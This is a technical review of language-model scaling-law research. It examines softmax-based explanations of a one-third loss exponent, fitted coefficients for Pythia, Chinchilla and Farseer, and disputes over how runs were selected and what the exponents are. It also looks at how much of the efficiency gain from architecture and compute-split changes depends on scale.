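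The evidence from loss curves is stronger. Liu and colleagues evaluated checkpoints of four Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on web text outside their training set. They fitted each model's loss as a constant plus c_τ/τ^α, with all three numbers free, and found exponents between 0.31 and 0.37. After they subtracted each model's constant, the curves for all four sizes lay on one line. The fit was better against τ (R² = 0.98) than against the number of steps (R² = 0.93). For OLMo-2, a newer open model family, the exponents were 0.35, 0.30 and 0.36 for models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters.

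The subtracted constant trades off against the exponent, as the loss floor did in the 2017 to 2024 fits. Kühn and colleagues reproduced the Pythia exponents and found that moving either end of the fitting window by one checkpoint could change them by much more than the reported statistical error. They also fitted the rate at which Pythia's top guess was wrong, again above a floor. The exponent was compatible with 1/3 for the 12-billion-parameter model, and two smaller models had somewhat steeper central values. The range from 0.31 to 0.37 therefore understates the uncertainty, although an accident of the fitting would not easily explain why seven models from two families all have exponents near 1/3.

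Liu and Gore fixed the exponent at 1/3 and fitted the coefficient c_τ separately for all eight Pythia sizes. The average was 0.865, and the values varied by about 5%, although the largest model has about 170 times as many parameters as the smallest. Model size therefore seems to have almost no effect on c_τ.

The toy formula can't predict the coefficient of 0.865, because e hasn't been measured. With 32,000 classes and Gaussian logits, the formula gives a coefficient of about 53/e^(1/3), which equals 0.865 only if e is about 230,000. An e that large is possible in principle, because Adam divides each gradient by its recent typical size and so moves parameters much further than a small raw gradient would. The formula does show how the coefficient should respond to a change in the data or the optimizer.

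### When the logits stop growing

In Pythia's output layer, the spread of the logits first grew at roughly the predicted cube-root rate and then levelled off. The loss kept falling as τ^(−1/3), which can't happen in the proportional student, whose loss falls only when s grows.

Liu and colleagues attributed this to Pythia's strong weight decay. Once the decay stops the weights from growing, the weights can still rotate towards better directions. When the researchers added weight decay to the toy model, the loss kept its 1/3 exponent for a while with s almost constant. They could not derive this result, but suggested that once a softmax produces peaked outputs, its gradients shrink as a power law in every direction of the weights, including the one that increases s.

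In a later paper from the same group, *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (September 2026), Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore looked for the missing growth elsewhere in the network. A transformer has a softmax in its output layer and many more in its attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. The paper examines whether a softmax in the middle of a network could slow the whole network's training.

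Their toy model has a gate, which uses a softmax to choose among eight matrices, followed by an output softmax. They varied how peaked the teacher's target was for each softmax. The loss fell as τ^(−1/3) if either target was peaked, and could fall much faster if neither was. When only the gate's target was peaked, the output logits stopped growing just as the loss began its τ^(−1/3) decline, and the gate's logits grew as τ^(1/3) from then on. Pythia shows the same pattern if attention is treated as the gate. Replacing the gate's softmax with either of two other saturating functions, or with real single-head attention, gave the same exponents.

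A softmax in the middle of a network doesn't feed directly into the cross-entropy loss, so the original derivation doesn't cover it. Liu and colleagues proved a more general result for any measure of the difference between the student's and the teacher's probabilities that is never negative, is zero only when they agree, and has a bounded gradient. Averaged over the data, such a measure falls as 1/s when s is large and s* is much larger, as long as the student is aligned with the teacher and near-ties occur. This is because only inputs with a gap below about 1/s still contribute much to the average. The choice of loss function changes only how much each of these inputs contributes, which affects the coefficient. For two competing options, the average is 0.82ρ/s for cross-entropy and 0.39ρ/s for the sum of squared differences between probabilities.

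If several softmaxes in a network must learn peaked distributions, each adds its own τ^(−1/3) term to the loss. The c_τ of a language model would then be a sum of contributions from many attention heads and perhaps the output layer. Speeding up one softmax would reduce c_τ by at most that softmax's contribution, and the exponent would stay the same until none of them contributed a τ^(−1/3) term.

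### Is attention the bottleneck?

Liu and colleagues checked Pythia's attention heads for the ingredients of this explanation. In the 12-billion-parameter model, many heads in the later layers had entropies low enough to count as peaked, some of them extremely low. The density of near-ties was above zero in most heads. Late in training, the logits of the peaked heads grew roughly as the cube root of training time, while those of the output layer did not.

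In OLMo-2, the heads in later layers were at most slightly below the threshold, and the most peaked ones were in early layers. The theory allows the bottleneck to be in any layer, since one peaked softmax would be enough. This makes the theory harder to refute, because a model with hundreds of heads is likely to contain at least one that matches it. Liu and colleagues did not fit the growth of the attention logits either, but compared it by eye with a line of slope 1/3.

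In their most direct test, they trained a new 160-million-parameter Pythia to match the logits of an already trained one using a squared-error loss, which bypasses the output softmax. If that softmax were the only bottleneck, both the logits and the loss should have converged much faster. The output layer's logits did level off, but the logits in some attention heads kept growing, and the loss late in training was consistent with τ^(−1/3).

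The run is good evidence that the output layer is not the only cause of slow training, but weaker evidence that attention is the cause. In the February experiments without a softmax, squared error on logits also gave a power law when the inputs had a power-law spectrum, so a slow tail doesn't by itself show that attention is the cause. Liu and colleagues chose the start of the tail by eye, and the tail contains only some of the 12 saved checkpoints. A more decisive experiment would vary how sharply attention has to concentrate and check whether the loss curve changes.

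### From training time to training data

Chinchilla's law and most others use the number of training tokens, D, where the theory has τ. The two are closely linked because large models usually see each token once, so D is the number of steps multiplied by the batch size, B. Under a common schedule, the learning rate rises quickly to a peak η and then falls along a cosine curve, so its average is about η/2. After D tokens, τ is therefore about ηD/(2B), and substituting this into c_τ/τ^(1/3) gives c_D/D^(1/3) with

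c_D = c_τ · (η/(2B))^(−1/3)

For Pythia's batches of 2 million tokens and a peak learning rate of 2.5 × 10^(−4), the conversion factor is about 2,520. Multiplying it by 0.865 gives a c_D of about 2,180, which matches the Pythia average of 2,178 that Liu and Gore report. Their values of c_D vary by 19% across model sizes, compared with 5% for c_τ, because the models had different peak learning rates, as expected if c_τ is the more basic quantity.

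On this account, a developer can lower c_D without changing the model or the data. Doubling η at the same batch size, or halving the batch size at the same η, would reduce c_D by 21% and halve the tokens needed to reach a given training loss. Noise limits both changes, since a higher learning rate needs a larger batch to stay stable. If η has to scale with the square root of B, a common rule that Liu and Gore adopt, then quadrupling the batch size raises c_D by 26% and doubles the tokens needed.

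The conversion can also turn a fixed exponent in τ into a variable exponent in D. Liu and Gore note that practitioners use larger batches for longer runs. If B grows as D^p and η as the square root of B, then τ grows as D^(1 − p/2), and the data exponent is (1 − p/2)/3. With p = 1/2 it would be 0.25 instead of 0.33. Liu and Gore treat this as a small correction that good tuning mostly removes. The February paper attributed Hoffmann and colleagues' data exponent of 0.28 to differences in schedules, but Besiroglu and colleagues' refit raised that exponent to 0.37, so it no longer falls short of 0.33.

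Liu and Gore argue that pre-training may be limited by the number of steps rather than the supply of text. In their account, the loss falls slowly because the gradients shrink as the logits spread out, not because the model lacks information that only new text contains. Once a dataset is large and varied enough to give accurate gradients, more steps over the same text could lower the loss as much as new text would. If so, a shortage of new text would matter less than developers fear.

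The existing fits can't test this, because a model that sees each token once takes more steps only by seeing more data. Cagnetta and colleagues' rival theory fits the same curves. In it, extra tokens help because they reveal correlations over longer distances, and repeating old tokens would reveal nothing new. Training on a fixed number of unique tokens while varying the number of passes would separate the two explanations, but Liu and Gore report no such run. Even if they are right about the average gradient, a model that repeats its data can eventually memorise it, which their toy models can't do because they draw a fresh input at every step.

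### Where the law should fail

Loss falls as the inverse cube root of training time only during an intermediate stage and under particular conditions. The theories make fairly specific predictions for other stages and conditions.

| Condition | What the loss does instead | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The student's spread is still small | Falls in a straight line with τ, with no power law | Derived for the toy model |
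| The target distribution is nearly flat | Falls exponentially | Derived, and toy runs agree |
| The student's spread is close to the target's | Falls exponentially | Derived, and toy runs with a decaying learning rate drop sharply at the end |
| Near-ties get rarer in proportion to the gap, reaching zero at an exact tie | Falls as τ^(−1/2) | Follows from the same integration |
| The learning rate is too high | Becomes noisy and stops improving | Toy runs |

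The law would also not apply to an optimizer that improves the weights faster than gradient flow. Liu and colleagues also suggest avoiding it with an output layer that chooses among groups of tokens instead of producing a distribution over the whole vocabulary. That change alone would not help if attention is the bottleneck.

Data could still set the exponent through the density of near-ties. Liu and colleagues think that any large collection of text contains enough ambiguous contexts to keep this density above zero, and their measurements in Pythia and OLMo-2 support this view. Their universality class is therefore wide, but whether a model belongs to it still depends on the data.

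Kühn and colleagues describe another way the data can determine the exponent of the total error, even when the cube-root law holds for every part of a task. They imagine a stream of separate sub-tasks whose frequencies fall with rank as a power law with exponent ν, each learned by its own small expert. Each expert's error falls as the inverse cube root of the number of examples it has seen. If ν is above 1.5, the total error also has an exponent of 1/3. Below 1.5, most of the total error comes from rare sub-tasks that the model has barely begun to learn, and the exponent is 1 − 1/ν, which is 0.2 for ν = 1.25. Token frequencies in real text have a ν close to 1, so if sub-tasks were distributed like tokens, the total error would hardly fall.

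The exponent of 1/3 returns if the model has room for only a limited number of sub-tasks. Once it has trained on enough examples of all of them, further training improves its performance on them, and the error approaches a floor set by the sub-tasks it has no room for. Kühn and colleagues suggest that Pythia may be in this position, since each model has a fixed size and had trained on about 170 billion tokens by the end of the fitting window. That would explain why the loss curves need a separate floor for each model size, although Kühn and colleagues caution that the fits alone don't establish it. The cube root would then describe training a model of a given size for longer, and a model with room to keep learning new sub-tasks could improve at a rate set by the data.

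## June 2026: the case for fixed exponents and for studying coefficients

In June 2026, Liu and Gore joined the mechanisms for training time, width and depth into a single law and drew a recommendation from it. Their argument rests on four premises:

1. The reducible loss of a large, well-trained language model is the sum of three terms, which come from limited training, limited width and limited depth.
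2. A generic mechanism fixes the exponent of each term: the softmax for training, superposition for width and averaging across layers for depth.
3. Today's models meet the conditions for all three mechanisms, and ordinary changes to data or architecture do not alter this.
4. The coefficients do respond to such changes, and they determine the best model shape, the best split of compute and the loss at a given budget.

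They conclude that understanding the coefficients is the key to near-term improvements in performance.

Liu and Gore call universality a hypothesis that needs more verification. They argue that its consequences are worth exploring now because the evidence already makes it plausible and the stakes are high. The paper's title includes the condition ("If Exponents Are Fixed"), but in the abstract they argue without it that generic mechanisms fix the exponents. Their advice, at least in the form they give it, is only as well supported as the claim that the exponents are fixed.

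### From three terms to one compute law

The combined law is

L = c_D/D^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L0

In the formula's more basic version, c_τ/τ^(1/3) replaces the data term. Liu and Gore expect the simple sum to hold for large, well-trained models, where terms that mix width, depth and training should be small. The rest of their paper follows from this formula and two counting rules, N ≈ 12m²ℓ and C ≈ 6ND.

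Take the model's shape first. Making a model 1% wider uses 2% more parameters, while making it 1% deeper uses only 1% more. Each change removes about 1% of its own term. At the best shape, a parameter spent on width lowers the loss as much as one spent on depth, so the width term must be twice the depth term:

c_m/m = 2c_ℓ/ℓ, and therefore m/ℓ = c_m/(2c_ℓ)

N does not appear in this ratio, so width and depth should grow in proportion, each as N^(1/3). The two terms then merge into one:

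c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ = c_N/N^(1/3), with c_N = 3^(4/3) · c_m^(2/3) · c_ℓ^(1/3)

This recovers a Chinchilla-style law with an exponent of 1/3 for both parameters and data. Next comes the split of compute. At a fixed C, 1% more parameters means 1% less data. The two terms have the same exponent, so the loss is lowest when they are equal:

c_D/D^(1/3) = c_N/N^(1/3), and therefore D/N = (c_D/c_N)³

Writing N and D in terms of C gives the compute law:

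L = L0 + c_C/C^(1/6), with c_C = 2 · 6^(1/6) · (c_N · c_D)^(1/2)

For a model with the best shape and split, the training, width and depth terms are therefore in the ratio 3:2:1. With Liu and Gore's Chinchilla numbers, the reducible loss at 10^21 operations is 0.54 nats, of which 0.27 comes from limited training, 0.18 from limited width and 0.09 from limited depth.

No coefficient appears in the ratio 3:2:1, which follows from the exponents and the two counting rules alone. If a new design lowered one coefficient, a developer who rebalanced the model would return to the same split at a lower total. The formulas also show how much each coefficient is worth. Substituting c_N into c_C makes the reducible loss proportional to

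c_D^(1/2) · c_m^(1/3) · c_ℓ^(1/6)

A 10% cut in the data coefficient therefore lowers the reducible loss by 5.1%, compared with 3.5% for the width coefficient and 1.7% for the depth coefficient. This ranking is a problem for part of the research programme, because Liu and Gore expect c_ℓ, which has the least effect on the loss, to respond most to new architectures. Their examples are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters, and looped transformers, which run the same layers several times. They also suggest that tuning the learning rate, batch size, schedule and optimizer may be one of the easiest ways to improve efficiency. This tuning acts on c_D, which has the largest effect on the loss.

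### The fitted coefficients

Liu and Gore fixed the exponents at their theoretical values and fitted the coefficients for three families of models. For Pythia, they first fitted each model's training curve to get a time coefficient and the loss the model would reach with unlimited training. They then fitted c_m, c_ℓ and L0 to those limiting losses. For Chinchilla, they took the losses that Besiroglu and colleagues had recovered and fitted them twice, once with separate width and depth terms and once with a single model-size term.

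The third family, Farseer, comes from Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), as part of *Predictable Scale*, a project led by the Chinese company StepFun. They trained about 1,000 models on up to 500 billion tokens each, using roughly 3 million GPU hours. Their 21 main model sizes range from 0.2 to 6.4 billion parameters, and each has a width 61 to 71 times its depth. Because this ratio hardly varies, Farseer can't separate c_m from c_ℓ and gives only c_N.

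| | Pythia | Chinchilla, separate width and depth | Chinchilla, model size only | Farseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data coefficient c_D | 2,178 ± 421 | 1,084 ± 11 | 1,076 ± 8 | 918 ± 6 |
| Width coefficient c_m | 539 ± 52 | 381 ± 8 | | |
| Depth coefficient c_ℓ | 7.26 ± 1.11 | 2.98 ± 0.21 | | |
| Model-size coefficient c_N | 555 ± 46 | 327 ± 4 | 374 ± 2 | 331 ± 3 |
| Compute coefficient c_C | 2,964 ± 311 | 1,605 ± 10 | 1,710 | 1,486 ± 10 |
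| Irreducible loss L0 | | 1.785 ± 0.006 | 1.762 ± 0.003 | 1.542 ± 0.005 |
| Best shape m/ℓ | 37.2 ± 6.7 | 64.4 ± 5.8 | | |
| Best token ratio D/N | 60 ± 38 | 36.4 ± 2.1 | about 24 | 21.3 ± 0.5 |

The token ratio of 24 follows from putting the third column's coefficients into the formula for D/N.

Liu and Gore describe the variation between families as modest given the large uncertainties. That is fair for Pythia, whose width and depth coefficients come from fitting three unknowns to six models. It is less fair for the other two, whose c_D values are 15% apart with stated uncertainties of about 1%. More seriously, nobody can tell what causes the differences, because the families had different training text, tokenizers, batch sizes and test sets. The tokenizer alone would change every coefficient, since the loss is in nats per token, although its effect on the scale of the loss cancels in the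 ratios m/ℓ and D/N. Liu and Gore attribute part of Pythia's high c_D to its large, constant batch size, which is plausible but untested. They ask for experiments that change one thing at a time and measure c_τ, c_m and c_ℓ after each change.

The two Chinchilla columns show a more basic difficulty, because they describe the same training runs but give different coefficients. The fit with separate width and depth terms gives c_N = 327, and the fit with model size alone gives 374. Cubing the ratio turns this 14% difference into token ratios of 36 and 24, which are six of the stated standard deviations apart. The stated uncertainties cover resampling the runs but not changing the form of the law, which matters far more here.

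Some of the gap probably comes from the models' real shapes. The N-only fit describes the models as DeepMind built them, whereas the other value of c_N assumes the ideal shape. Liu and colleagues found that Chinchilla's depth grew as the 0.67 power of its width, so the ratio of depth to width was not constant. Another part comes from the trade-off with the floor, since the lower c_N goes with the higher L0. Chinchilla's c_N is about the same as Farseer's in one fit (327 against 331) and 13% above it in the other, so which family appears to have the better architecture depends on the fit.

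### Flat optima

The disagreement over D/N has almost no practical cost. At a fixed compute budget, training with x times the best token ratio multiplies the reducible loss by

(x^(1/6) + x^(−1/6)) / 2

For x = 1.5, the factor between ratios of 24 and 36, the increase is 0.2%. At 10^21 operations, a ratio of 24 gives 2.6 billion parameters and 63 billion tokens, while a ratio of 36 gives 2.1 billion parameters and 78 billion tokens. The difference in loss is about 0.001 nats, far less than the variation Kaplan and colleagues saw between random seeds. Even for a threefold error in the ratio, the increase is only 1.7%.

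Loss is similarly insensitive to shape. With the best ratio at 64, the formulas give a reducible loss 5% above the minimum at ratios of about 24 and 157, close to the range of 20 to 180 that Liu and Gore give. In an independent experiment, Li and colleagues varied the shape at a fixed parameter count and also found a broad, flat optimum. Liu and Gore note that Pythia, GPT-3 and Farseer all have shapes near the predicted optimum, but they call this unsurprising because developers had probably explored shapes already. The match is also weak evidence for the theory, since a flat optimum would give developers little reason to choose a shape precisely.

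The practical use that Liu and Gore develop most fully is calculating the best shape and token ratio, which would cut the reducible loss by a few per cent for a developer whose choices are already roughly right. Lowering c_D, c_m or c_ℓ would bring a larger gain, but that requires knowing what makes a coefficient high, and the formulas take the coefficients as given.

### Which runs count

The scaling law holds only for large, well-trained models, so Liu and Gore excluded some runs before fitting it. They removed the 10 runs with the least data from Chinchilla's 245 and the 80 runs with the highest loss from Farseer's 404. For each dataset, they tried a range of cutoffs and kept the one that gave the smallest average standard error for the fitted parameters.

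This is a reasonable way to find where a power law begins, but it also favours the theory. A standard error shrinks when the remaining points lie close to the formula, so the procedure tends to keep the runs that agree with the fixed exponents. Liu and Gore then let the exponents vary, refitted the same runs and offered the result as support for the fixed values. The agreement would be stronger evidence if they had chosen the runs without using the formula. The average also combines errors of very different sizes. On Chinchilla, the stated uncertainty is about 11 for c_D and 0.006 for L0, so if they averaged the raw errors, the data and width coefficients almost entirely determined the cutoff.

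The Farseer rule has another weakness. Liu and Gore discard high-loss runs as under-trained, but a run can also have a high loss because the model is small, and the law is supposed to describe how loss depends on size. Removing runs by their loss can therefore distort the slope of the remaining runs. Removing them by the amount of data, as they did for Chinchilla, is safer.

How much does the choice matter? Liu and colleagues had fitted nearly the same Chinchilla runs four months earlier with a different rule, dropping the 40 with the highest loss. The two sets of exponents make a useful comparison:

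| Runs kept | Exponent | Free fit | Predicted | Distance in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, 235 | Width | 0.87 ± 0.06 | 1 | about 2 |
| | Depth | 0.97 ± 0.20 | 1 | under 1 |
| | Data | 0.34 ± 0.01 | 1/3 | under 1 |
| Chinchilla, 203 | Width | 0.98 ± 0.08 | 1 | under 1 |
| | Depth | 1.2 ± 0.3 | 1 | under 1 |
| | Data | 0.30 ± 0.01 | 1/3 | about 3 |
| Farseer, 324 | Model size | 0.30 ± 0.01 | 1/3 | about 3 |
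| | Data | 0.349 ± 0.009 | 1/3 | about 2 |

Changing the cutoff moved the data exponent by 0.04, four times its standard error. Under one cutoff rule the width exponent is low and the data exponent is right, and under the other the reverse is true. In the earlier study, the exponents stayed similar when Liu and colleagues dropped more than 40 runs, which is reassuring. They also fitted the law to a random 80% of the runs and used it to predict the other 20%. The average error was 0.40%, no worse than on the fitted runs. Because the split was random, this tests how well the formula interpolates, not whether the exponents hold at a larger scale.

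### What "broadly consistent" covers

Liu and Gore call the free Chinchilla and Farseer exponents "broadly consistent" with their predictions. The case for this is stronger than the last column of the table suggests. Published standard errors assume that the formula is exact, but everyone in the field agrees that it is an approximation. A theory of the leading terms allows small corrections at finite size, which would slightly shift a measured exponent. The width prediction also came from geometry, before anyone had fitted a width exponent to Chinchilla. All three predictions are within about 15% of the measured exponents, which is hard to attribute to chance.

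The trouble is that Liu and Gore give no size for the corrections, so it is unclear what value would have counted against them. Farseer's 0.30 for model size might be 1/3 with a correction, or it might simply be 0.30. The free width and depth exponents from the 235 Chinchilla runs lean the same way. If the two terms fall as m^(−0.87) and ℓ^(−0.97), the best shape gives a model-size exponent of

(0.87 × 0.97) / (0.87 + 2 × 0.97) ≈ 0.30

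The uncertainty on this figure is at least 0.02, so it is compatible with 1/3 too, and Besiroglu and colleagues' direct fit gave 0.348.

The difference in exponents has little effect on the returns from compute, but it matters much more for the coefficients. Farseer's free exponents combine into 0.161, compared with 0.167 for the theory. At a billion parameters, however, N^(0.033) is 2, so a Farseer fit with an exponent of 0.30 would need a c_N of about 165 to give the same loss as 331 with an exponent of 1/3. The stated uncertainty on 331 is 3. When Besiroglu and colleagues left the exponents free, the standard error of their data coefficient was 62% of its value. Liu and Gore's is 1%, but nearly all of that precision comes from assuming the exponent.

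The constant token ratio depends on the same assumption. By the general rule in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026), the best ratio of tokens to parameters, D/N, scales with compute C as C^((a−b)/(a+b)), where a is the exponent for parameters and b the exponent for data, so it is constant only if a = b. Farseer's free exponents imply that the best D/N falls by 16% for every tenfold increase in compute. For Chinchilla, the evidence favours near equality. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) refitted the recovered losses with three ways of counting parameters, and the best ratio stayed around 20, falling by about one token per parameter or less for each tenfold increase in compute.

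Liu and Gore add a check that relies less on the full formula. They grouped runs with similar compute, C, and found the best model size in each group. That size grew as C^0.51 for Chinchilla and C^0.52 for Farseer, and the lowest loss followed C^(−1/6) closely, with R² values of 0.9995 and 0.995. The growth in model size is good evidence that a and b are nearly equal, but any equal pair would produce it. The high R² values are weaker evidence than they appear, because the loss floor could be adjusted to improve the fit.

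### A different reading of the Farseer runs

Li and colleagues, who produced the Farseer data, reject both the simple sum and the fixed data exponent. Their main method is to subtract, for each model size, the loss at data size √2D from the loss at data size D. This cancels L0 and every other term that doesn't depend on data, which avoids the trade-off with the floor. The difference shows how quickly extra data lowers the loss for a model of that size.

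If the terms simply add, this difference should be the same for every model size. Li and colleagues found that it varied systematically with size. For any one model it fell as a clean power of D (R² = 0.98), but the power changed with N. Their fitted law is

L = U(N) + B(N)/D^(A(N))

where U, B and A are all smooth functions of model size. It puts the data exponent A at 0.42 for a model of 0.2 billion parameters, 0.31 for 1 billion and 0.21 for 6.4 billion. On this reading, Liu and Gore's 0.349 is an average over models that don't share an exponent.

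Li and colleagues tested their law on six runs outside the fitted range, including one with 25.1 billion parameters, about four times the largest in the fit. The law's average error was 0.50%, compared with 2.68% for a Chinchilla-style sum with free exponents. No one has tested Liu and Gore's fixed-exponent law this way, and the 25.1-billion-parameter run would be a good test.

There are reasons to doubt that the data exponent halves. Li and colleagues' law has nine adjustable constants, so it can fit many kinds of imperfection in the runs. They chose each run's learning rate and batch size by a rule that depends on both N and D, and aimed for adequate settings rather than the best ones. Liu and Gore's basic variable is dynamic time, τ, so such a rule could give different exponents in D even if the exponent in τ were always 1/3. The larger models also had less data for their size, with at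 most 14 tokens per parameter for the 6.4-billion-parameter models and up to 1,800 for the smallest.

Li and colleagues' law predicts that the best D/N for a training run rises steadily with compute, while Liu and Gore's predicts that it is constant. Li and colleagues point out that recent models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 do train on many more than 20 tokens per parameter. But developers have another reason to do this, which is that smaller models are cheaper to run. Developers' choices are therefore weak evidence about which law is right.

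### Early and late training

Cagnetta and colleagues derive the data exponent from correlations in text and predict values of 0.14 to 0.19. Liu and Gore accept that these values agree with measurements and propose that the two theories describe different stages of training. Early on, a model's output distributions are still fairly flat and the softmax is almost linear, so the exponent depends on the data. Later, the distributions become peaked, the softmax becomes strongly nonlinear, and the exponent settles at 1/3. If both regimes exist, the open questions are which one matters for language models and what determines which one applies.

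The proposal is attractive because it explains why careful experiments have found different exponents. Small models trained on modest datasets, as in Cagnetta and colleagues' study, would be in the early stage. The proposal also fits the pattern that measured exponents are lower in small experiments than in large ones.

The reconciliation's weak point is its definition of "early" training. Liu and Gore's cutoff for Chinchilla removes runs that had too little training to follow the law, and the reconciliation assigns low exponents to undertrained models. If "early" means only "not yet on the cube-root curve", no measurement could contradict either claim. The spread of the logits is an independent marker, since under the softmax theory it must exceed about 4.5 for a vocabulary of 32,000. Liu and Gore recorded this spread at each Pythia checkpoint. The reconciliation predicts that as the spread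 passes the threshold, a single model's loss curve will bend from a shallow slope to a steeper one, and that the shallow slope will depend on the training text.

The Farseer pattern is hard to explain this way. According to Liu and Gore, the training term is the same for models of every size, so a large model and a small one that have seen the same data should be at the same stage and have the same exponent. Li and colleagues instead found lower exponents for larger models. Either their training settings distorted the exponents or the training term depends on model size after all. Pythia's time coefficient varies by only 5% across sizes, which supports the first possibility. But all the Pythia models were trained with the same batch size on the same number of tokens, so this distortion would not have arisen there.

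### Does the advice follow?

If the exponents are fixed, only the coefficients can improve within the current class. Researchers could still look for a better exponent outside that class, so to justify concentrating on coefficients, Liu and Gore would also need to show that lowering them is more likely to produce gains soon. They restrict their claim to the near term, which makes it easier to accept, but they don't estimate how far any coefficient can fall.

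Their theory also suggests how to change the exponents, since it attributes them to specific parts of the design. In an essay earlier in 2026, Liu predicted that better scaling would come from new architectures and sketched three possibilities. If layers built on one another instead of averaging, the depth term might fall exponentially. A fixed depth would then be enough, so the parameter count would grow only as m², and the compute exponent would rise from 1/6 to 1/5. If instead training converged exponentially, a fixed number of steps would be enough, and the exponent would be 1/3. With both changes, the exponent would be 1/2, and halving the reducible loss would take 4 times the compute, compared with 64 times today. Liu calls this the most optimistic case. Only the width term would then remain, and Liu has no proposal for improving it.

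Compared with these numbers, the gains from studying coefficients look smaller. They are also safer, since nobody has built the architectures in Liu's sketch, and the value of a lower coefficient doesn't depend on his mechanisms. The blog post *The Scaling Laws Are In Our Stars Not Ourselves* (2025) takes the opposite view of exponents, arguing that the dataset determines the general shape of scaling laws, but it agrees that the coefficients depend on both the dataset and the type of model. So there is good reason to study coefficients even if the data determine the exponents. Liu and Gore acknowledge that in that case the best shape and token ratio may need separate measurement for each domain.

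Liu and Gore hope that studying the coefficients will show how to leave the class. They don't describe how this would work, but the toy models suggest a mechanism for two of the three terms. In the softmax model, the training coefficient shrinks as near-ties between the top two options become rarer, and if the frequency of near-ties falls to zero in proportion to the gap, the exponent changes from 1/3 to 1/2. In the attention model that Peng and colleagues built to explain the depth law, the depth coefficient depends largely on how much the layers' predictions differ, and if they didn't differ, there would be no 1/ℓ term. A coefficient that can be pushed towards zero may therefore offer a way to leave the class. This doesn't work for the width term, because the interference follows from packing many vectors into few dimensions.

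To notice a better exponent, though, researchers would have to stop holding the exponents fixed in their fits. Otherwise the improvement would look like a coefficient that kept falling as the models grew, and a fit at one scale would not show that decline.

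## 2021 to 2026: changes that moved an exponent and changes that moved only a coefficient

Several groups have changed one part of the training method, left the exponent free and checked whether the compute-equivalent gain, f(C), stays constant as compute grows.

### From recurrent networks to transformers

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues analysed hundreds of historical language models in 2024 and estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for that figure by testing the main innovations of the period. They also cite Whitfill's argument that the estimate may be about ten times too high, because the more efficient historical models also tended to use more compute.

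They began with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time, retuning the learning rate after each swap. They then compared the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3 nats, the lowest loss that every version reached.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising activations before each block instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer instead of plain stochastic gradient descent | 1.67 |
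| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encodings | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU activation function | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm instead of layer normalisation | 1.09 |
| Choice of learning-rate schedule | under 1.05 |

These gains don't multiply. Reverting the activation function, normalisation, position encoding and schedule together removed a gain of only 1.33 times, where multiplying the results of the separate tests predicted 3.55. All the changes since the LSTM gave a combined gain of 7.9, where multiplication predicted 21.7. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that an old component works worse inside a modern network than in the network it was designed for, which would make tests of one component at a time exaggerate the value of each. Even with generous allowances from the literature for better data, better tokenizers and mixture-of-experts designs, their total at this small scale was about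 76, far below 22,000.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained families of models to see whether the gains grow with compute. The transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million. All trained on web text, with 40 tokens per parameter and a learning-rate rule fitted separately for each family. The team set L0 at 1.9 nats, close to the fitted value for every family when L0 was left free, and fitted a power law to the best runs above 10^16 operations.

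The modern transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale because its exponent is higher (0.093 against 0.067). The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4 nats, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 nats. At the compute levels of 2017, when the transformer appeared, the fitted lines put this gain at about 77. Ho and colleagues had attributed a gain of 60 to the same transition.

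The "retro" transformer, with the four components reverted, had an exponent of 0.089, which Gundlach and colleagues treat as equal to the modern transformer's. Their confidence intervals are narrow enough to separate the two values, but they omit errors from tuning and from the choice of L0, which are probably larger. Even if the difference of 0.004 were real, the modern design's gain over the retro one would grow by a factor of only 1.8 for each million-fold increase in compute, compared with nearly 50 for the transformer's gain over the LSTM. So four widely adopted improvements to the transformer moved the coefficient a little and the exponent hardly at all, as Liu and Gore would predict.

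The LSTM result contradicts the older claim by Hestness and colleagues that architecture shifts the scaling curve without changing its exponent. It is consistent with Liu and Gore, whose universality class covers current language models. It shows that a change of architecture can cross the boundary of a universality class, as the move from LSTMs to transformers did in 2017.

It is less clear how steep the LSTM's line would be with better training. Gundlach and colleagues used a single recurrent layer because two layers did worse at both ends of the range. If LSTMs also have a loss term that shrinks only with depth, widening the model can't reduce it, and the fitted exponent would be too low. They also tuned only the learning rate at each size, and note that finding good scaling recipes for transformers took the field years. However, they cite Droppo and Elibol (2021), who also found steeper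 scaling for transformers than for LSTMs in speech modelling.

### A bad split can look like a worse exponent

Switching from Kaplan's recipe for dividing compute between model size and data to Chinchilla's also gave a gain that depends on scale, although no exponent of the underlying law changed. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that Hoffmann and colleagues' law was true and calculated the loss a developer would get by following Kaplan's advice, under which model size grows as C^0.73 and data as C^0.27, where C is compute.

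Their formula gives the Chinchilla split a gain of 1.5 at 10^17 operations, 1.0 at 10^19, 3.4 at 10^22 and 18 at 10^24. The two recipes agree near 10^19, which is within the range that Kaplan and colleagues studied. At large scale, a model built to Kaplan's recipe has too little data, so the data term dominates and the reducible loss falls as C^(−0.27 × 0.28), or C^(−0.076), compared with C^(−0.154) for the best split. A line fitted to such models would give about half the true exponent, and a later correction to the split would look like a breakthrough in scaling. This is why Liu and Gore's claim concerns models with a good shape and a good split.

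### Where the 88% comes from

Gundlach and colleagues estimated the combined gain for 2023 from their measurements, using 1.3 × 10^22 operations as the compute of a notable model. Switching from LSTMs to transformers, with compute split between parameters and data in Kaplan's way, contributes a factor of 352. Moving to the Chinchilla split contributes 3.7, and all the changes whose gain does not depend on scale contribute 2.6, including a factor of 2 from mixture-of-experts designs. These factors multiply to about 3,360. The two scale-dependent changes together contribute a factor of 1,309, or 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

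The 88% is a share of the reconstructed gains. Measured against the original 22,000, the same two changes would account for 72%. The remaining factor of 6.5 could come from better data or tokenizers, from many small innovations, or from an error in either estimate.

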